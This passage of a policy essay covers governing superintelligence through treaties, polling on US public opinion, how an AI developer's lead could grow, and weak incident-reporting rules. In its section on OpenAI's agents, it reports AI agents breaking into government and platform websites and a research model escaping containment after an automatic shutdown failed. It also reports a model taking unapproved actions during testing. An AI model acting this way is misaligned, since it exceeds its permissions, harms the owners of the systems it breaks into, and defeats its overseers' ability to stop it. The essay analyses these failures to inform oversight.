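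The leading country has obvious reasons to refuse a halt. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and the halt would hurt industry and financial markets. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A country that was behind might refuse for much the same reason as Stalin did. It would have to admit inspectors and stop its research while the leading country went on using stronger models. If it expected to catch up, or to steal what it needed, it would also lose that chance. Each side would suspect the other of hiding chips.

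Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote the arms-control chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explain that inspections would be so intrusive because military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors looking for one would see much of the other. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through distinct hardware. That could calm fears about particular weapons, but a civilian laboratory could still start an intelligence explosion.

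The draft may also have come late. It focuses on training because Scher and colleagues assumed that nobody had yet built an AI that could do a large part of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control how people use it. In 2026, AI companies were already delegating a growing share of their research to models.

If a state built superintelligence anyway, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The treaty therefore ultimately relies on the same kind of threat as MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as the most likely way to get a treaty, because states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues suggest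 that governments could begin by sharing AI safety research, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have no company that could build a superintelligence. Their options depend on what else they have:

| Kind of state | What it could do | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
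| Nuclear power with weak AI, such as Russia | Threaten retaliation, sabotage datacentres, steal models | Fear of escalation, and too few chips to run what it stole |
| Supplier of chips or chipmaking machines, such as the Netherlands | Withhold machines, parts and repairs | Existing chips keep working |
| Host of foreign datacentres, such as the United Arab Emirates | Set conditions, or cut the power | The developer can move its work elsewhere |
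| Rich market, such as the European Union | Regulate, fine or ban the system | Its own people lose the benefits |
| Small or poor state | Use open-weight models, or negotiate as part of a group | Weaker models and little bargaining power |

According to Delaney, Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete. Its nuclear arsenal also gives it the strongest protection of any country that can't compete in AI. Fearon argues that a nuclear state without advanced AI is still dangerous to invade and can resist coercion on its most vital interests.

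The Netherlands has leverage through ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already bars ASML from selling its best machines to China, largely at American request, and could in principle block sales to the United States too. But this would only slowly affect a company that already had its chips, and Washington could respond with tariffs or by cutting off the American parts that ASML needs. A joint threat by the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would be much harder to ignore, but Taiwan and South Korea would be threatening the country they rely on for defence.

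Governments without any such advantage could reduce their dependence on a foreign system. They could keep open-weight models running for essential services, so they would lose less if a foreign government cut off their access, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. They could also pool their money to build a shared model, though it would probably be behind the leaders from the start.

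Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of these countries to join a treaty if the United States and China led it. The two powers could offer them security and access to permitted AI, and impose sanctions on those that refused. At first, only the two powers would sit on the council governing the agreement. Other governments would avoid domination by a single country's superintelligence, but the United States and China would decide when anyone could build superintelligence.

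## What polls, elections and everyday use show

In a democracy, a government that signs a treaty, seizes a company or hands decisions to a machine eventually has to face voters. If the public is going to refuse a superintelligence, opposition to AI should already be common and starting to affect elections and laws. If people are gradually going to come to depend on one, they should be using AI more every year, whatever they tell pollsters. In 2026, the United States showed considerable signs of both opposition and growing use.

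### Opinion about AI in general

Small changes in wording can move a poll result a long way. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five pollsters chose people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. More people were negative than positive in every survey, including these three:

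| Pollster | Sample | Question | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, March 2026 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 2,545 adults, October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |

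The positive share varies so much mainly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people took, and Ipsos didn't. The trend is easier to interpret than the level. Concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked its question, and by more than five to one in 2026.

Most Americans also want AI companies to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC on 24–28 September 2026. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay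 and Sanders, 2026).

People who say AI is developing too fast can have very different reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone would give the same answer, but might not be satisfied by a law that protected truck drivers.

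The share of Americans who say they fear that AI threatens humanity depends on how pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. But when Ipsos asked in October how great the risk of extinction was, only 33% called it high, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). So most Americans worry about the danger, and perhaps a third think it is large.

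People worry more about the humans who control AI than about the machines. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This fits Kolodny's idea of subordination, which implies that people would be angrier at a superintelligence's owners than at the system itself.

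Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. A Gallup scientist quoted in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) also found high levels of worry in Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and several other Western countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, likewise found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew in many countries between 2022 and 2025. If American voters forced their own companies to stop, people in other countries might not demand the same of theirs.

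### Opinion about superintelligence itself

Very few pollsters have asked about superintelligence. The most detailed survey is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which a polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults by text message or through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm first told them that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and that it could outmanoeuvre human organizations, improve itself and coordinate things like global shipping better than people do.

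Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports a poll in which about 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% thought developers should build it only after confirming they could control it and make it safe. Only 16% were content for companies to build it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

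Probably no more than 30% of Americans oppose superintelligence on principle. Someone who objects to a superior mind on Estlund's or Pettit's grounds would still object if the system were perfectly safe, but the 34% would let developers go ahead in that case. The share who object on principle could be much lower than 30%, because many of those who said "never" may doubt that anyone will ever make superintelligence safe. Also, people who would allow a company to build a superintelligence haven't necessarily agreed to let it govern them.

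The survey also asked people to rate possible reasons not to develop it. About 66% thought human extinction was a good reason, and 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making and about power becoming concentrated in the technology's creators. These differences are too small to be meaningful, so most people who object seem to consider control by AI and control by its owners equally good reasons to stop.

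The pollsters tested how well people knew what current AI could do. Of those who scored high, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low, so opposition doesn't seem to come from ignorance. However, people who called themselves experts or used AI every day were more favourable.

Many people already seem resigned to superhuman AI. About 67% expected it to arrive, and only 23% thought governments or technical limits would prevent it. Since 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, at least 31% of adults (64 + 67 − 100) opposed its development but expected it anyway. They are in much the same position as the AI company employee who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome.

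The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its description of the technology may have made respondents more anxious. For example, the institute told them that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks. But it also mentioned benefits, and 67% of respondents agreed that solving all major scientific challenges would be a good reason to build superintelligence.

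Another advocacy group got similar answers with different wording. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 and found that 82% didn't want companies to build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they controlled it. The parties were almost identical, with 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreeing. The group then made voters choose between pairs of policies:

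| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on stronger AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on stronger AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved stronger systems safe. A campaigner could truthfully report that Americans prefer a ban by 63% to 17%, and an AI company that they reject one by 66% to 21%. Other pollsters who offered a milder option also found it more popular than stopping altogether. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% favored slowing down and 30% favored stopping until the systems' safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) led with the finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

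Americans may have become more hostile to the idea over time. In a 2018 survey (Zhang, 2019), people gave mixed support to developing "high-level machine intelligence", although they expected it to do more harm than good. They put the chance of its arriving within ten years at 54%. But that survey defined the technology differently and offered no option to wait for proof of safety, so the two results don't establish a trend.

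### Letting AI decide for a government

Researchers have also asked people whether they would let AI make public decisions, though always about systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

In a Pew survey from June 2025, majorities accepted a role for AI in forecasting the weather, looking for benefit fraud and identifying criminal suspects, but most people wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. People may be more willing to let a machine find things out than to let it decide who gets what. High stakes alone can't explain the difference, because a false match in a police search can send someone to prison.

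In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about the much bolder idea of cutting the number of legislators and giving their seats to an algorithm. Across the European countries, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were against it. The university's researchers linked the European result to disappointment with politicians. That seems plausible for Spain and Italy, but 75% of Chinese respondents also supported the idea, and people in China usually report high trust in their government in surveys. The questionnaire also didn't say who would program the algorithm, which may have made the idea easier to support.

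People see AI decision-making as more legitimate when humans are involved. In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an online experiment with 572 people that compared decisions made by European Union politicians, an AI system, or both together. Participants thought AI acting alone was illegitimate. They rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and the results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. The public would probably also accept the Wisconsin court's approach to COMPAS. But the experiment only measured whether people liked having a human in the process. It couldn't measure whether that human would ever overrule the AI, so the public might be fully satisfied with a finance minister who signed every reform her AI system proposed.

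Politicians have tried similar ideas in practice. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman named Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promised to let an AI system shape his policies, and got 179 votes. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Opposition legislators disrupted parliament and called the appointment unconstitutional. Although the idea appealed because the minister wasn't human, Albania kept a human in charge, since the presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella.

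Few Americans use AI to make their own political decisions. Labow reports that 21% had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue in the 2026 elections, and only 10% to decide how to vote.

### A billion users

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The next day, Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were worried about human survival. A month later, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Many people use both companies' products, so adding the figures would count them twice. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%.

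This is partly because the people who fear AI and the people who use it most are often different people. Civiqs (2025) found that the most frequent users had very positive opinions of AI but were a fairly small group. Gallup's international survey also found that people who used AI more tended to trust it more and worry less. Gallup doesn't know whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. If use reassures people, opposition should fade as the technology spreads. But in the United States, use and pessimism have grown together, which counts against this, at least for now.

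Many people must both use AI and fear it. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. Young adults had the widest use in the Civiqs survey, yet Ipsos found them the most negative, with 65% of people under 30 saying that AI was bad for society. (The AI Policy Institute found the reverse, with concern rising steeply with age. It recruited people through online panels that anyone could join, and Roser warns that such panels can give badly wrong results, citing an example that involved people under 30.)

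People can use AI and still want it restricted without contradicting themselves. Suppose a paralegal believes that AI will ruin her profession. If she stops using it, her firm will still buy it and her colleagues will still finish their work sooner, so she will work longer hours and AI will develop just as fast. She might reasonably use it every day and vote for a law that restricted it for everyone, much as some drivers support a congestion charge. Her employer may also expect her to use it, leaving her no real choice. In NORC's surveys, daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same seven months.

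She could also enjoy using a chatbot that summarizes contracts and still want to ban superintelligence, because the chatbot has few of the powers that frighten people about superintelligence.

The user numbers are therefore weak evidence that people would consent to a superintelligence, and better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that reliance can grow without anybody choosing it. Weekly use doesn't show that people depend on AI, though, since most could still write their own emails if ChatGPT closed tomorrow. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of adults thought there was a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, but this concern has not persuaded many of them to use it less.

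### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, along with its survey results. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its signatories included five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the actor Stephen Fry, the Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complained in the announcement that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed.

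The second condition would require public acceptance before anyone built the system, whereas political toleration requires only that people don't force its removal afterwards. The Statement doesn't explain how to measure buy-in. A referendum, a legislative vote and polls could give different results, and most of the world's people couldn't vote in an American referendum. By any of these measures, 16% would be too few.

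The signatories hold varied political views, which shows that opposition to superintelligence isn't tied to one party. They may not be able to agree on much else, though, and worry about AI is becoming more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* later reported 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

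### From worry to votes

Voters can hold an opinion for years without making any politician act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Those who expected extinction but didn't name AI made up 25% of the sample. Only about 2% of the sample expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7% of everyone who expected extinction, so voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

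People probably care at least somewhat about extinction. Someone with two choices may put rent and healthcare first because she sees those bills every month. She may also see no way to vote on extinction, since 39% of adults in the September AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. And some people may tell a pollster that the end of humanity is likely because saying so has no consequences for them, without believing it enough to change what they do.

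AI became a more prominent issue as the midterm elections approached. In late September, 71% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), preferred candidates who supported stricter AI safeguards. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on datacentres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

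In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer said that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favoured safety rules did well. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, funds Transformer's publisher, so this second claim might need independent confirmation. But safety campaigners would not welcome the judgement that AI decided few votes, and that judgement fits Jain's figures.

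Superintelligence was not among the main issues in WilmerHale's account, but voters may still slow its development for other reasons. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new datacentres, according to ABC News, and a county that refuses one over electricity bills also denies an AI developer computing power. The AI Policy Institute found that this opposition fell when datacentres came with conditions. 57% of voters preferred a ban on local datacentres to allowing one with no rules on its AI, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing one with safety requirements and help for workers.

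Very little of this concern has become binding law. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop them from building anything. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The day before Quinnipiac published that figure, the White House and the companies agreed on a commitment that left audits to the companies' own boards. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Strong legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

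Some opponents have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further work on the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A lawsuit can succeed without majority public support if a judge accepts its argument. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have generally had to show that an unfair practice cost them money or property, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The case shows that some organized groups want a halt enough to sue for one, but it is much weaker evidence of what the public would support.

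Voters have occasionally stopped a powerful technology at the last moment. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, and in November 1978 it held a referendum on whether to switch it on. The "no" side won with 50.5% of the vote, and the plant never opened. Voters faced a single yes-or-no question about one plant, and nobody yet relied on its electricity. When an AI company already has a billion users and improves its models every few months, voters have no similar point at which to decide unless a government creates one.

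### A system nobody has met

People who answered the Future of Life Institute's questions were reacting to a short description and couldn't draw on experience, as they could when Ipsos asked whether AI was good for them. A pollster in 2006 who asked people whether they wanted to carry a device that recorded everywhere they went might have found strong opposition, but would have learned little about whether they would use smartphones. Experience could also reduce support, since a single frightening mistake by a superintelligence might turn people who had approved of the idea against it.

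The 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed it was safe are especially hard to predict, because they would have to decide whose confirmation to accept. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientists all ranked above the companies. But one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. If scientists disagreed in public, as they do now, these people could either support or oppose allowing it.

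High approval ratings in surveys taken after a superintelligence arrived might mean only that the system was persuasive or that people depended on it.

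## How large a lead could grow and whether governments would see it

Most of the forecasts so far assume that somebody acts in time. A government that wants to take over a company has to learn what the company has built while its executives still obey courts. A rival state that plans sabotage has to notice that a project has crossed a red line that state has set. Whether either government finds out in time depends on how fast the leading developer pulls ahead and how much outsiders can see of the models it uses internally.

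If a lead grows publicly over several years, governments can respond with hearings, laws and lawsuits, as they do with other industries. A fast but visible lead would make an emergency takeover or an attack by a rival more likely. If the lead grew quickly and out of sight, the company might be beyond anyone's control before officials first met to discuss it.

### How three months could become years

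Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival, so the rival will be able to do in three months what the leader can do today. The leader then builds a system that can do AI research, and its research starts to run ten times faster. Over the next three months, the rival only gets to where the leader started, while the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The lead is still three months by the calendar, but it now represents 30 months of ordinary progress. If research runs thirty times faster, it represents 90 months, or 7.5 years.

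Thirty months before December 2026, the leading models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seven and a half years before that date, the best-known language model was GPT-2, whose stories often stopped making sense within a few paragraphs.

The calculation assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once and then holds steady, that each further advance is no harder than the last, that nothing leaks, and that the rival keeps working at the old pace. If the leader's speed instead rises steadily from one to ten times the old pace over the three months, its lead equals 16.5 months of the rival's work.

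The assumption about the rival matters even more. A company three months behind has models that are nearly as good, and they probably speed up its research too. If its research goes five times faster, the company covers the three-month gap in about 18 days. The leader makes six months of progress in that time, so its lead is worth six months instead of 30. A runaway lead therefore requires a fairly sharp threshold above which AI helps research enormously and below which it helps much less, and nobody knows whether one exists.

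### What would hold the leader back

Computing power is the most obvious limit, because researchers still have to wait for chips to test new ideas. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. A reader discussing an essay by Kwa, a researcher at the testing organization METR, gives one possible reason for the gap. If half of a project's time goes on work other than coding, and more code can't replace that work, even instant coding would only double the project's speed, and coding 12 times faster would make the project about 1.8 times as fast.

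AI also makes it easier to try ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. But Brinsa points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

A rival could quickly shrink a lead by stealing the leader's model. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. However, the thief would get only the model that existed that day. Two months later, a leader working at ten times the old pace would be ahead of the stolen model by what used to be 20 months of progress.

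Rivals also learn by training their models on a released model's answers and by hiring people who know how the leader built its models. The first method doesn't work on a model the company keeps to itself. The second would work less well as AI took over more of the research, because fewer people would know anything useful to a rival. Both methods would therefore start to fail at about the time the lead began to grow.

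Open-weight models limit how far everyone else can fall behind, at least for now. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot publishes the parameters of its Kimi models. But if open-weight models are a few months behind the leader, the arithmetic above applies to those months too, so a government that relied on them could still fall years behind.

### How close the companies are now

In June, Cotra described ChatGPT and Claude as "fairly interchangeable" and put the leading American companies within a few months of each other.

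Her comparison covers only products the public can use. As of 15 July, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had an internal system called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall than anything it had released. OpenAI's mathematics papers also came from an unreleased model. Outsiders can't compare such systems, so they don't know how far apart the companies are.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about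 80% of the increase.

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic might be pulling ahead, but METR also suggested that the company's earlier scores may have been too low, or that rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Even if Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, a three-month lead would be worth six months, which is far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

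Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI development from accelerating further over the next year. So far, AI mainly helps people do their research, but Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

### What companies have to report

Few laws require a company to tell a government about a model it uses only internally. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, comes closest. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the company writes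 the assessment, and the law provides no state inspectors to check it. Most of the law's definitions of an incident involve death or injury, so a company might not have to report that an agent broke into a website if no one was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But the AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a company could arguably use a model for its own research for months without having to tell the Commission.

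These laws also rely partly on how much computation a developer used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the laws, uses the legal thresholds, but its older internal safety framework doesn't depend on them. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could fall below the computation threshold.

Companies also have some freedom over what they promise. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

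OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test major models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has similar arrangements, has examined Claude Mythos 5 and reported that it took actions the testers hadn't approved. But this access depends on agreements with the companies, and testing before release can come long after a company has started using a model internally.

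### OpenAI's runaway agents

In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without authorization. OpenAI didn't notice, and Görgen reports that Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. The agents seem to have done little damage, and the SEC said they had not reached non-public information. Transluce also reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into an Education Department website, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

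Another agent got past restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. It left the case off a list of incidents it published a few days later. The company says it found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patient records.

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring new models well enough during tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered all training and use of models with tools. It had paused some training for two weeks and was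 keeping its largest planned run of one kind on hold.

The new safeguards failed a month later, on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline reached a chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

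Training has since resumed without live internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

To its credit, OpenAI chose to stop, which cost it money. But the US government learned about its own websites from a small outside laboratory and the company responsible. These agents were also much weaker than a superintelligence, which might be better at avoiding notice.

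Delays like these would matter much more if research sped up. The table converts some of them into progress at the old pace:

| Delay | At twice the old pace | At ten times | At thirty times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The failed shutdown (2.5 hours) | 5 hours | 25 hours | 75 hours |
| New York's deadline for incidents (72 hours) | 6 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| California's usual deadline for incidents (15 days) | 30 days | 5 months | 15 months |
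| California's summaries of internal risk (3 months) | 6 months | 30 months | 7.5 years |

Quarterly summaries are a reasonable way to follow AI at its 2024 pace, but during an intelligence explosion, officials could be reading about models several generations behind the newest.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They couldn't confirm that the models were well aligned,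 and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After reading examples that the public version left out, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. It was less open about the evidence on research speed. For that assessment, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, but it neither asked for nor received access to the models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, and it implies that a leak would shrink Anthropic's lead. But the public and most officials have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

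The public report had also said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public therefore learned of this possibility almost four months after 15 July.

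Outside scrutiny can also help a company learn what its own models have done. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of 481 million records, which found no other cases of similar severity.

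In October Anthropic gave METR staff much the same access to its systems as an employee has. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people, it has close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. The last objection seems the most important for governments, because a bank supervisor reports to the state and can call on its powers, while METR can only publish what it finds, within limits it has agreed with the company. OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with METR and three other organizations.

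More access may not be enough, because the tests are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

Officials who saw the danger in time would still need a way to act on it. In August 2026 Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analysed how they could lose it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, starts from a plan like the draft treaty by his colleagues Scher and Abecassis, which limits the computation that developers may use in training. He identifies 15 developments that could make such limits costly or impossible, in four groups:

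| What could go wrong | Examples | How hard it would be to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments lose track of chips | Smuggling, secret military datacentres, many new chip factories | Mostly difficult |
| Limits on training stop working | Better methods, training spread across many small sites | Difficult or almost impossible |
| Someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model | The model leaks, or spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
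| Governments can't agree to act | Public dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections | Reversible or difficult |

His third group includes models that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, even if they were harmless themselves. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. A government could watch every large datacentre and still miss a copy in a rented office. A company also couldn't prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and software is easy to duplicate.

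Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold reduction would take about four years at the lower rate and little more than one at the higher. The range is too wide for a government to plan sensibly around any one date, and Barnett thinks there may be no clear warning before it is too late. He therefore wants governments to prepare now, even if they see no reason yet to restrain AI.

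He proposes five steps. Governments should find existing chips and require new ones to report their location, while encouraging small customers to rent computing power rather than buy it. They should use export controls to keep chip production in a few places. They should pay for technology that shows whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. They should require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and could station permanent inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power stations. The United States and China should start sharing information about their datacentres and internal models.

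None of this would stop AI development, and most of it would help even a government that only wanted to know what was happening. But better surveillance of companies would also give a president more power over them.

### Switching off the datacentres

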